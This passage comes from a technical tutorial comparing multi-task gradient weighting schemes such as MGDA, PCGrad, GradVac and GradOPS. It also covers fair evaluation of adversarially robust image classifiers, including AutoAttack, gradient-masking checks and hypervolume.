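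Equal weights look better here because the losses are symmetrical and on the same scale. If loss 1 were multiplied by 9, equal weights would end at y = 0.8 and MGDA near y = 0.2, because MGDA gives more weight to the loss with the smaller gradient. IMTL-G would still end at y = 0.57. The preferable result depends on how much each task matters, so Pareto stationarity does not determine it.

MGDA could still outperform fixed weights by reaching points they miss, as it did in the three-task robot experiment with a linear network. It could also find a lower minimum of a non-convex loss, or stop at a point that generalises better to new images. Its convergence proof guarantees none of these benefits. Hoang and colleagues' language-model experiments applied the schemes separately to blocks of parameters. For each of the four models, the average scores of MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad on the training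 languages were within 0.7 points of each other. The differences in where the schemes can stop therefore had little effect there, perhaps because fine-tuning ended before any of them reached a stationary point.

The same may be true of robust training, where early stopping often ends the run while the losses are still changing. The useful test for a pair of clean and adversarial losses is whether MGDA or IMTL reaches a combination of clean and robust accuracy that no fixed weighting matches.

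## Changing gradient directions with PCGrad and GradVac

Unlike MGDA and IMTL, PCGrad and GradVac change the task gradients before adding them with equal weights. When the angle between two gradients is too wide, they turn one towards the other. PCGrad turns conflicting gradients until they no longer conflict, while GradVac turns gradients to an angle based on how closely the two tasks' gradients have recently aligned.

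### PCGrad step by step

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues makes a working copy of every task's gradient on the shared parameters. For each copy, it then does the following:

1. Go through the other tasks in random order.
2. If the copy, gi, has a negative inner product with another task's original gradient gj, replace it with gi − (gi·gj / ‖gj‖²) gj. This removes the component along gj and leaves gi perpendicular to gj.
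3. Otherwise leave the copy unchanged.

The optimizer receives the sum of the finished copies.

For the earlier pair g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), the inner product is −4. PCGrad turns g1 into (4, 0) + (4/2)(−1, 1) = (2, 2) and g2 into (−1, 1) + (4/16)(4, 0) = (0, 1). Their average is (1, 1.5), which has inner products of 4 and 0.5 with the original gradients. With a step size of 0.1, loss 1 falls by 0.4 and loss 2 falls by 0.05, whereas loss 2 rises under equal weights.

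When two gradients conflict at an angle φ, PCGrad's projection shortens both by a factor of sin φ, so the ratio of their lengths stays the same. Each loss falls sin²φ times as much as it would if the network followed that task's gradient alone, which is half as much at 135 degrees. The decreases are therefore proportional to the squared lengths of the gradients, which makes them more unequal than under IMTL-G or MGDA. If g1 were ten times longer, PCGrad would still lower loss 2 by 0.05, but it would lower loss 1 by 800 times that amount.

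A gradient's length doesn't affect how far it turns the others. If g2 were a thousand times shorter, PCGrad would still turn g1 into (2, 2). A nearly finished task can therefore redirect the whole update, even if its remaining gradient is mostly noise.

PCGrad changes the direction of each gradient, but its update is always a weighted sum of the original gradients. No weight is negative, because step 2 only adds positive multiples of other gradients. In the example, the sum is 1.25g1 + 3g2, which has the same direction as 0.29g1 + 0.71g2. For two conflicting tasks, the weights, scaled to sum to 1, always lie between equal weights and the IMTL-G weights. They approach equal weights as the angle between the gradients nears 90 degrees, and the IMTL-G weights as it nears 180. If the two gradients have the same length, PCGrad differs from equal weights only in the size of the step.

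### Where PCGrad stops

Yu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for two convex losses. If the step size is small enough, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. The proof shows that a step of size t from a point with conflicting gradients lowers the summed loss by at least

(t/2) · (1 − cos²φ) · ‖g1 + g2‖².

This is positive unless the gradients cancel or point in exactly opposite directions. In the second case, the projection removes both gradients and training stops, even if the summed loss could still fall much further.

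Two convex losses usually have many such points. With the losses x² + (y − 1)² and x² + (y + 1)² from the comparison of end points above, a PCGrad run that starts at (1, 0.9) and takes very small steps follows the same path as the plain sum until the gradients begin to conflict. It then leaves that path and stops at (0, 0.38), between the end points of equal weights and IMTL-G. Liu and colleagues, who introduced CAGrad, criticise PCGrad for this dependence on the starting point, because a run can end up favouring a task that nobody chose to favour.

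Unlike MGDA, PCGrad keeps training the shared parameters when one task's gradient reaches zero, because it then simply follows the other gradient.

The guarantee is weaker for real networks, whose losses are not convex. For these, Yu and colleagues show only that PCGrad either reaches a point where the cosine between task gradients is −1 or comes close to a stationary point of the summed loss. Their bound on how long this takes is about five times larger if the cosine falls to −0.9 than if it never drops below zero, and about 50 times larger if it falls to −0.99.

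For more than two tasks, the proof requires the PCGrad update to stay within 60 degrees of the plain gradient. It also relies on the update being no longer than the plain sum, which is false even for the example pair, where the update has length 3.61 and the sum has length 3.16.

### Why the order matters with three tasks

With two tasks, a PCGrad step never raises either loss to first order. With three, removing one conflict can bring back another. Suppose the gradients are

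g1 = (12, 0, 0), g2 = (−1, 2, −1) and g3 = (−1, −1, 2).

Each gradient conflicts with the other two, and a step against their plain sum raises losses 2 and 3. If PCGrad compares g1 with g2 first, it changes g1 to (10, 4, −2). This still conflicts with g3, so PCGrad projects again and gets (7, 1, 4), which is perpendicular to g3 but conflicts with g2 again. Because g1 is so long, it dominates the sum, and loss 2 rises. If PCGrad compares g1 with g3 first, g1 ends as (7, 4, 1) and loss 3 rises instead.

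A random order spreads this damage across the tasks. Yu and colleagues found that a random order worked better than a fixed one on 50 simulated robot tasks.

### GradVac

PCGrad leaves two gradients unchanged when their cosine similarity is positive, even if it is much lower than usual. Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) noticed this in *Gradient Vaccine* while studying machine translation between English and 25 other languages. They treated each language pair as a task and trained a network whose 375 million parameters were all shared across tasks.

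Gradients were most similar for related languages, such as French and Spanish, and less similar when translating from English than into English. Many pairs had positive cosines for most of training, so PCGrad rarely changed their gradients. Wang and colleagues argue that each pair should have its own target cosine, because a value that is normal for two distant languages may be harmfully low for two close ones.

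If the cosine c between gi and gj is below the pair's target T, GradVac adds a multiple of gj to gi:

gi′ = gi + [ ‖gi‖ (T√(1 − c²) − c√(1 − T²)) / (‖gj‖ √(1 − T²)) ] gj.

The multiple makes the cosine between gi′ and gj equal to T. With T = 0, the bracket simplifies to −c‖gi‖/‖gj‖, which equals −gi·gj/‖gj‖². This is the coefficient in PCGrad's projection, so PCGrad is GradVac with a constant target of 0.

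In the example, c is −0.71. With a target of 0.5, the bracketed term for g1 is 3.15, so g1 becomes about (0.85, 3.15). Similarly, g2 becomes (0.58, 1). A step of 0.1 against their average lowers loss 1 by 0.28 and loss 2 by 0.14. A higher target therefore moves the update further towards the task with the shorter gradient.

The target is a moving average of the cosines measured so far. It starts at 0, and after each comparison GradVac replaces it with

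(1 − β)T + βc.

Wang and colleagues chose β = 0.01, so the average covers roughly the last hundred steps. If the target is 0.3 and the measured cosine is 0.1, GradVac turns the gradients until their cosine is 0.3, then lowers the target to 0.298. The best version keeps a separate target for each layer of the network.

Under this rule, tasks that conflict persistently get a negative target, and GradVac then corrects their gradients less than PCGrad does. With a target of −0.5, the example pair becomes (3.15, 0.85) and (−0.58, 1), and a step against their average still raises loss 2 by about 0.04. GradVac therefore does not guarantee that both losses fall, even with only two tasks.

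A target close to 1 can also make the step much longer. For example, raising the cosine from 0 to 0.99 makes the adjusted gradient about seven times longer. Wang and colleagues mention restoring the original length, but they found this unnecessary.

### The original experiments

Yu and colleagues obtained PCGrad's most striking results on simulated robot tasks. A network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in one benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in another, while the same kind of network trained without it learned fewer than half the tasks in either. Separate networks for each task matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more training samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger one.

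Yu and colleagues also tried using only the direction of PCGrad's update or only its length. Both versions did worse than the full method, and using only the length did much worse.

The results on images were more modest. With 20 groups of classes from CIFAR-100 as tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. It also raised the accuracy of a specialized architecture from 74.7% to 77.5%. On Cityscapes, it improved the segmentation score from 53.04% to 53.59%, but the absolute depth error rose from 0.0144 to 0.0171. On CelebA, its error was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for MGDA. Yu and colleagues did not report a result for equal weights on CelebA.

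On NYUv2's indoor scenes, the training losses fell about as fast with PCGrad as without it, but PCGrad gave a lower validation loss on two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues concluded that PCGrad acts mainly as a regularizer in supervised learning. Kurin and colleagues, who matched PCGrad's robot results with equal weights, later gave a similar explanation.

Wang and colleagues first compared GradVac with other schemes on translation between English and four languages: French, Czech, Hindi and Turkish. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations (higher is better).

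| Method | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each language pair | 20.53 | 22.03 |
| Plain joint training | 22.48 | 25.61 |
| MGDA | 20.37 | 25.65 |
| PCGrad, whole model | 22.65 | 25.79 |
| PCGrad, layer by layer | 22.87 | 25.93 |
| GradVac, constant target | 22.99 | 25.85 |
| GradVac, whole model | 23.30 | 25.99 |
| GradVac, layer by layer | 23.89 | 26.34 |

Using a moving target and treating layers separately both helped. The gains were larger when translating from English, where gradients were less similar. Separate networks were still better for French and Czech, which had the most training data.

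On the full set of 25 languages, GradVac raised the average score for translation into English from 26.71 to 27.21. In a test of recognising names in 12 languages, a pretrained language model scored an average of 83.8 with GradVac, 83.1 with PCGrad and 82.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues tuned GradVac more than the methods they compared it with. They searched over its β, the parts of the network it treats separately and the languages it applies to, but mostly kept the other methods' default settings. The extra tuning probably doesn't explain all of GradVac's lead over PCGrad, because even the weakest moving-target setting they list scored 23.30, which is higher than PCGrad's best score from English.

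The comparison with plain joint training is less reliable. How often each language is sampled acts much like a task weight, but Wang and colleagues tried only two sampling rules, one of them only in the largest experiment.

### Removing every conflict

*Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GradOPS to stop the result from depending on the order of the projections. If a gradient conflicts with any other, GradOPS makes it perpendicular to all the others at once. In the three-task example, g1 becomes (4, 4, 4) whatever the order, and the summed update lowers all three losses.

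With this protection, loss 1 falls by little more than half as much as under PCGrad, because GradOPS removes more of g1. GradOPS also removes the components on which gradients agree. If g1 conflicts with g2 but agrees with g3, the projected g1 no longer helps task 3. When projection reduces every gradient to zero, GradOPS uses MGDA for that step.

Zhu and colleagues add a second stage that reweights the projected gradients to deal with unequal lengths. This stage measures how far the update moves along each task's original gradient. Tasks making less progress get more weight if the setting α is below 0 and less if it is above 0. With two tasks and α = 0, GradOPS is the same as PCGrad.

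The table gives the average percentage worsening on NYUv2 relative to separate networks (lower is better). It also gives the average AUC for predicting income, marital status and education from census records. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (higher is better).

| Method | NYUv2 | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.50 | 0.9333 |
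| PCGrad | 5.72 | 0.9365 |
| GradVac | 5.16 | 0.9363 |
| MGDA, using shared features | 5.64 | 0.9388 |
| IMTL-G | 0.36 | 0.9378 |
| GradOPS, no reweighting | 4.32 | 0.9371 |
| GradOPS, best α | −0.23 | 0.9396 |

On NYUv2, removing every conflict improved on PCGrad by 1.4 points, and reweighting added another 4.6. IMTL-G, which does no projection, came within 0.6 points of the best result. Unequal gradient lengths therefore seem to have done more harm than the conflicts PCGrad did not remove. On the census data, adding similar reweighting to PCGrad raised its score from 0.9365 to 0.9384.

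The best α was −1 on NYUv2 and −3 on the census data, and Zhu and colleagues report results for several values instead of choosing one beforehand. They also tried 100 sets of fixed weights, but applied them to gradients that GradOPS had already projected, so the search doesn't show whether GradOPS beats a well-tuned weighted sum of the losses.

### Resolving conflicts in separate blocks

Projecting gradients across the whole model can miss local conflicts. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a positive inner product, so PCGrad doesn't change them, even though their second components have opposite signs. Hoang and colleagues found that conflicts between languages were often concentrated in the early or late layers of a language model. They applied PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad separately to each of the parameter blocks into which training software already divides a large model. The task weights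 can then differ between blocks, so the complete update is no longer a weighted sum of the task gradients with one weight per task.

The main benefit was lower memory use, because the software never holds a complete gradient for every language. For a model with 4 billion parameters, peak memory was 39.1 GB, compared with 55.2 GB for whole-model schemes and 36.3 GB for ordinary fine-tuning.

Applying PCGrad in blocks rather than to the whole model hardly changed quality. It scored 64.0 in blocks and 63.6 on the whole model, and for a model with 8 billion parameters the scores were 69.2 and 69.3. Block size also made little difference, although Wang and colleagues had found that GradVac worked better when applied to each layer than to the whole model or to each parameter matrix.

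In principle, smaller blocks create more points where training can stop too early. Suppose the gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and each parameter is its own block. The gradients have opposite signs in both blocks, so PCGrad reduces both to zero and the parameters don't change. A step against (3, 2) would lower both losses, and so would the step from applying PCGrad to the whole model. Exact cancellation like this is unlikely in blocks with hundreds of millions of parameters. Hoang and colleagues prove convergence for their versions of MGDA and CAGrad, but not for PCGrad.

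### Signs that projection is not helping

An update that shrinks while the plain sum of the gradients stays long is one warning sign. For two conflicting tasks, PCGrad's summed update has length sin φ · ‖g1 − g2‖. The curvature bounding measure ξ is the square of this length divided by the squared length of the plain sum. The table shows both lengths for gradients as long as those in the example pair.

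| Angle | Plain sum | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 135° | 3.16 | 3.61 |
| 150° | 2.86 | 2.64 |
| 170° | 2.62 | 0.94 |
| 179° | 2.59 | 0.09 |

When the angle between task gradients is near 180 degrees, PCGrad almost stops, although equal weights would still make progress on the summed loss. Adam's rescaling of its steps partly masks this slowdown. Yu and colleagues did not see it in practice, and they note that mini-batch noise makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely.

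But noise also weakens PCGrad's correction. The noise assumed in the MGDA example raises the squared lengths of the two gradients to 160 and 20. PCGrad then adds only 4/20 of g2 to g1 and 4/160 of g1 to g2, and the average update is (1.45, 0.6), close to the (1.5, 0.5) that equal weights give. Loss 2 rises by about 0.09 on average. If PCGrad gives clearly different results with larger batches, noise is a likely reason.

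Noise affects GradVac differently because its target is the average of the measured cosines. Random variation alone puts about half of the measurements below this target, so GradVac turns the gradients on about half of all steps, whether or not the tasks interfere. Wang and colleagues got slightly better results when they applied GradVac only to the languages with less data. They suggest this is because these languages have fewer examples in each batch.

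If no gradients conflict, PCGrad's update is identical to the plain sum but takes more computation. In Yu and colleagues' image experiments, training took up to 12 hours and 10 GB of memory with PCGrad, compared with 8 hours and 6 GB without it.

Counting the steps on which PCGrad acts can overstate its effect, since noise often produces slightly negative cosines. For two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.02, PCGrad makes the step 2% longer and leaves its direction unchanged. A better check is to log the angle between PCGrad's update and the plain sum of the gradients. If the angle stays near zero, a run with equal weights and a slightly different learning rate should give almost the same model.

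## Comparing weighting schemes for robust models fairly

A weighting scheme can seem better than fixed weights because the baseline was badly tuned, the test attack was weak, or the summary of the results was misleading.

### A test protocol

The first step is to fix everything except the weighting scheme. All runs should use the same architecture, losses and training attack, including its budget, number of steps and target. Xin and colleagues also kept the batch size and number of training steps the same for every scheme. Any penalties added to the loss should also match, because changing them can shift accuracy enough to hide the effect of a scheme or be mistaken for it. When Ghamizi and colleagues removed the ξ penalty from GAT, clean accuracy rose from 73.70% to 83.47% and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 48.38% to 44.34%.

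Next, the scheme under test should get as many tuning runs as the baseline's sweep of fixed weights. If the sweep tries nine weights at three learning rates, the scheme should also get 27 runs, spread over the same learning rates and its own settings, such as GradVac's β.

The best configurations then need several runs with different random seeds. A significance test on one pair of trained networks can't replace these runs. Ghamizi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the images that only one of two classifiers gets right. Suppose network 1 alone is right on 400 test images and network 2 alone on 300. The test statistic is (|400 − 300| − 1)² / 700, or about 14, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. These two networks almost certainly differ in accuracy, but retraining both with new seeds could reverse their order.

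Each run also needs a rule for choosing which epoch's model to keep, because robust accuracy often peaks long before training ends. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the robust test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 jumped after the first learning rate drop, at epoch 100, and then fell significantly. A scheme will look more robust if its model comes from just after the learning rate drop and the baseline's comes from the last epoch. Every scheme should therefore use the same selection rule, based on accuracy on attacked validation images held out from the training set.

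Finally, clean and robust accuracy should come from the same saved model. If a table takes each from its own best epoch and those epochs differ, no single saved model achieved both results.

### Why PGD-10 cannot settle a comparison

PGD-10 overstates robustness much more for some models than for others. In the GAT experiments, the model trained with Jigsaw was 6.1 points less robust under PGD-10 than the model without an auxiliary task, but 2.6 points more robust under AutoAttack.

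Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. A classifier gives each class a score z and converts the scores to probabilities p. For the correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

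(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are 10 for the correct class and 7 and 4 for two others. The correct class has a probability of 0.95, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability of the correct class now rounds to 1 and the others to 0. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

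Extra steps do not solve this problem, and with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising. Even for a model without obvious masking, accuracy under 50-step PGD can be higher than under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% under PGD-50 and 75.28% under AutoAttack for the same network. This 2.93-point gap is larger than the 1.85 points that the MeanSparse method added to the network's PGD-50 accuracy.

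### What AutoAttack contains

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, called DLR, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, which uses gradients to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and sees only the network's outputs, with 5,000 queries

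Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. It checks its progress at set points and halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best perturbation it has found.

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, removes the dependence on scale. In its basic form it is

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

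For the example above, the DLR loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, both before and after multiplying the scores by 100. Across 43 models, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. Replacing the best version of ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD, while keeping cross-entropy, lowered it by only 0.8 points, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

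AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot exceed accuracy under any one of them. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. One model had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, almost 22 points higher than that of an older network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, that model scored 36.45% and the older network scored 44.04%.

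AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 gradient steps per image, plus queries, so running it after every epoch is impractical. Researchers can use PGD to choose the epoch and then test the chosen models once with AutoAttack. Shortened versions of AutoAttack save time but give less comparable numbers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points above the official ones.

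### Signs of gradient masking

Robust accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes. If measured accuracy levels off well above 10%, the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

Large gaps between attacks are another sign. The table gives some of Croce and Hein's results, in percent, for three CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255. The networks are by Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues.

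| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the Mądry network, the attacks behave as expected. The three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and Square, which has less information, does less damage. On the Atzmon network, the cross-entropy attack barely works because almost all of its gradient entries are zero. On the Xiao network, FAB finds no adversarial examples and Square does more damage than every gradient attack.

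Square is a black-box attack, so it has no access to the network's weights or gradients. White-box attacks have that access and should do at least as well. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a black-box attack that outperforms white-box attacks, or a large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack, as a sign of gradient masking. A narrow win is weaker evidence. Square beat the best white-box attack by 0.6 to 5.6 points on eight of nine networks for handwritten digits, including some with high robust accuracy under every attack.

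Passing one check for gradient masking is not enough either. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that one robust model was 59.22% accurate under 20 PGD steps and 59.08% under 500. One would expect such a small drop without masking, but it can also occur with masking, because PGD can stall on a masked model. The same model passed a second check, because a one-step white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 63.49%, while a one-step black-box attack left it at 83.93%.

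Masking can also vary between seeds. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied TRADES, which trains on the clean loss plus a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. With identical settings on CIFAR-100, some seeds gave models whose PGD-10 accuracy was far above their AutoAttack accuracy. Choosing the best seed by PGD-10 would favour those models, so every seed in a comparison needs an AutoAttack test.

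### RobustBench as a plausibility check

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Bunzel analysed, tests robust models with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks designed for a particular defence, and its goal is to show the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy. Weighting schemes change only the training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network and AutoAttack should usually be adequate.

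The table gives reference values for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The leaderboard figures come from Bunzel. The figures for PreActResNet-18, a fairly small network, come from *Robust Alignment* (2026), which compares adversarial training methods, including AWP and SOVR.

| Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 with AWP | 81.11 | 50.09 |
| PreActResNet-18 with SOVR | 81.90 | 49.40 |
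| Average of 98 RobustBench models | 87.49 | 53.44 |
| Most robust RobustBench model | 93.6 | 75.28 |

If a paper reports 65% robust accuracy for a small network without extra data, the most likely explanation is a weak attack or an error. A baseline far below these values is also a warning sign, because the weighting scheme may only be making up for poor training. These values are comparable only with results for the same dataset, budget and attack. On CIFAR-100, for example, the average RobustBench model reaches just 66.61% clean and 32.12% robust accuracy.

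### Why one result per scheme is not enough

A scheme that beats equal weights only on robust accuracy may just have shifted weight towards the adversarial loss. Even if it beats them on both clean and robust accuracy, another fixed weighting may do better.

Averaging the two accuracies does not solve this problem, because the ranking depends on the kind of average. *Robust Alignment* uses the ordinary mean, which puts SOVR ahead of AWP by 65.65 to 65.60. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower value, puts AWP ahead by 61.93 to 61.63. Xin and colleagues found a similar reversal in translation, where MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score but below it when French and Chinese counted equally.

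A better comparison plots each method's front, which consists of all its results that no other run of the same method dominates. Some schemes have no setting that moves them along the front. IMTL-G, for example, has none because it ignores the scale of the losses. If one result from such a scheme lies beyond the sweep's front, it shows that the scheme reaches a combination the sweep missed, but it gives no information about the rest of the front.

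### Hypervolume and its direction

Hypervolume summarises a set of results in one number. For two accuracies, each result defines a rectangle with one corner at the result and the opposite corner at a chosen reference point, often (0, 0). The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) gives the general definition, but its "adversarial hypervolume" is a different quantity that measures one model's confidence across perturbation sizes.

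Take two invented schemes. Scheme A reaches 85% clean and 45% robust accuracy in one run, and 80% and 50% in another. Scheme B has a single result, 82% and 49%. With the reference point at zero, the areas are

A: 0.85 · 0.45 + 0.80 · 0.50 − 0.80 · 0.45 = 0.4225

B: 0.82 · 0.49 = 0.4018.

A has the larger hypervolume only because it has two results. Individually, they cover 0.3825 and 0.40, both less than B's result, and neither dominates it. Someone who needs at least 82% clean accuracy and as much robustness as possible should choose B. Choosing at random between A's two networks to get 82% clean accuracy would give 48% robust accuracy, one percentage point less than B's robust accuracy.

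The choice of reference point can also determine whether A or B scores higher. If results count only above 75% clean and 45% robust accuracy, the reference point is (0.75, 0.45), and the areas become 0.0025 for A and 0.0028 for B.

For errors, which should be low, the reference point moves to the opposite corner, (1, 1). A's results become (0.15, 0.55) and (0.20, 0.50), and B's becomes (0.18, 0.51). The areas are again 0.4225 for A and 0.4018 for B, and larger is still better. If the reference point stayed at zero, the areas would be 0.1075 for A and 0.0918 for B. A smaller area would then be better for single results, but each additional undominated result enlarges the area, so A would be penalised for having two.

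If a paper reports the area that the results do not dominate, lower values are better. Here, that area is 0.5775 for A and 0.5982 for B. Ghamizi and colleagues describe their hypervolume as the dominated volume but treat lower values as better, so their ranking of schemes is hard to interpret.

### A checklist for published tables

- Did every scheme use the same losses, penalties and training attack, with equal tuning?
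- Does the baseline include a sweep of fixed weights?
- Are the differences larger than the variation between seeds?
- Do both accuracies come from the same saved model, chosen on validation images?
- Does the robust accuracy come from AutoAttack on the full test set, and is it no higher than under any of AutoAttack's parts?
- Do white-box attacks do at least as much damage as black-box ones?
- Are the results, including the baseline's, close to those of similar networks on RobustBench?
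- Does the scheme's result dominate the baseline's, or does it trade one accuracy for the other?
- If the table gives hypervolumes, what are the reference point, the direction and the number of results per scheme?

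## Five weighting schemes in adversarial training with an auxiliary task

Most tests of these schemes involved no adversarial training. The most direct exception is the GAT paper, in which Ghamizi and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 classifier with equal weights, MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad and GradVac. With one of three auxiliary tasks, MGDA beat the other specialized schemes on both clean and robust accuracy, but equal weights still had the highest clean accuracy. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that MGDA gives the best clean and robust accuracy.

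### How GAT trains a classifier

GAT stands for Guided Adversarial Training. It adds a small head for an auxiliary task to the classifier's penultimate layer, so the two tasks share everything up to that layer. Each update has five steps:

1. If the auxiliary task is Jigsaw or Rotation, scramble or rotate the images in the batch.
2. Run PGD against the ten-class loss to produce perturbed copies of the images.
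3. Compute both tasks' losses on the clean images and on the perturbed ones.
4. Compute a penalty equal to ξ, the curvature bounding measure, for the two tasks' gradients.
5. Let MGDA choose the weights, and update the network with the weighted sum.

Macro, the vehicle-or-animal task, needs no change to the images. After training, GAT disables the auxiliary head, which leaves an ordinary classifier.

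With one auxiliary task, there are four losses and a penalty. Ghamizi and colleagues describe MGDA's role in three different ways. Their pseudocode passes all five terms to MGDA but receives only three weights, their appendix mentions four losses, and their main equation leaves the penalty unweighted.

The difference matters because MGDA stops wherever any of its gradients is zero. The penalty reaches its minimum of zero when the two task gradients point in the same or opposite directions, so its own gradient is also zero there. If the penalty is one of MGDA's losses, the shared parameters could stop changing at such a point even if the classifier is still poor. Training is unlikely to reach such a point exactly, but near one MGDA would give the penalty most of the weight.

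Ghamizi and colleagues chose MGDA, arguing that other schemes assume gradients never point in exactly opposite directions, which adversarial training can't guarantee. This is a weak reason to prefer MGDA, because MGDA also stops when two gradients are exactly opposed. Equal weights would keep lowering the summed loss unless the gradients also had the same length.

They also cite Sener and Koltun's shortcut through shared features, although their pseudocode uses gradients on the shared parameters. If the experiments used the shortcut, MGDA would have ignored any conflict between the clean and adversarial losses.

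The main experiments used a ResNet-50 encoder and 400 epochs of gradient descent. Both the training attack and the main test attack were PGD-10 at 8/255. The perturbations targeted only the ten-class task.

### The results of the five schemes

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10, in per cent. Adversarial training without an auxiliary task gave 74.49 / 39.09.

| Scheme | Macro | Jigsaw | Rotation |
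|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 77.49 / 38.24 | 55.01 / 40.50 | 42.29 / 34.43 |
| GradVac | 64.11 / 35.56 | 44.67 / 36.24 | 57.71 / 40.17 |
| IMTL | 69.63 / 48.21 | 42.05 / 33.84 | 59.61 / 39.93 |
| MGDA | 73.70 / 48.38 | 43.99 / 32.95 | 56.51 / 36.13 |
| PCGrad | 63.76 / 44.74 | 41.60 / 33.80 | 56.38 / 41.59 |

With Macro, MGDA beat IMTL, PCGrad and GradVac on both robust and clean accuracy, though it led IMTL by only 0.17 points in robust accuracy. Compared with equal weights, it gained 10.1 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.8 points of clean accuracy, a trade-off many users would accept.

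The ranking was different with the other two tasks. With Jigsaw, equal weights beat all four schemes on both measures, and MGDA had the lowest robust accuracy of the five. With Rotation, MGDA beat equal weights on both measures, but GradVac and IMTL beat MGDA on both. PCGrad had the highest robust accuracy with Rotation and nearly matched MGDA's clean accuracy.

None of the 15 models beat training without an auxiliary task on both robust and clean accuracy. MGDA with the Macro task came closest, gaining 9.3 points of robust accuracy and losing 0.8 points of clean accuracy. For MGDA, switching from another task to Macro made more difference than switching from IMTL to MGDA.

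### Two results for equal weights

Ghamizi and colleagues report two results for equal weights with Macro, 77.49 / 38.24 in the appendix and 83.00 / 32.16 in the main text. Both also appear in another table, which compares several kinds of adversarial training with equal weights and labels the first result "Goodfellow" and the second "Mądry". Researchers usually associate Goodfellow with single-step perturbations and Mądry with multi-step ones, but Ghamizi and colleagues do not explain how their two versions differ.

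The main experiments follow Mądry's approach, so the second set of results seems better suited as the baseline. Using it changes the comparison for every task.

| Auxiliary task | Equal weights, "Goodfellow" | Equal weights, "Mądry" | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | 77.49 / 38.24 | 83.00 / 32.16 | 73.70 / 48.38 |
| Jigsaw | 55.01 / 40.50 | 64.90 / 20.25 | 43.99 / 32.95 |
| Rotation | 42.29 / 34.43 | 68.23 / 25.43 | 56.51 / 36.13 |

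Compared with the "Mądry" runs, MGDA has higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy with all three tasks. Equal weights are therefore no longer better on both measures with Jigsaw, nor is MGDA with Rotation. Shifting weight from the clean losses to the adversarial ones would produce the same pattern. Ghamizi and colleagues do not report MGDA's loss weights, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference comes from such a shift.

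The comparison with TRADES favours MGDA more clearly. TRADES with Macro and equal weights scored 60.73 / 42.76, and MGDA beat it on both measures. At MGDA's clean accuracy, a straight line between the TRADES and "Goodfellow" results reaches only about 39% robust accuracy, well below MGDA's. So changing the kind of adversarial training did not bring equal weights up to MGDA's result, at least under PGD-10. A sweep of fixed weights might have done so, but the experiments did not include one.

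### What "greedy" means

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that MGDA finds combinations of clean and robust accuracy that "greedy gradient algorithms" miss, and they list equal weights, GradVac and PCGrad as greedy. In computer science, a greedy method takes the option that looks best at the current step, regardless of its effect on later steps.

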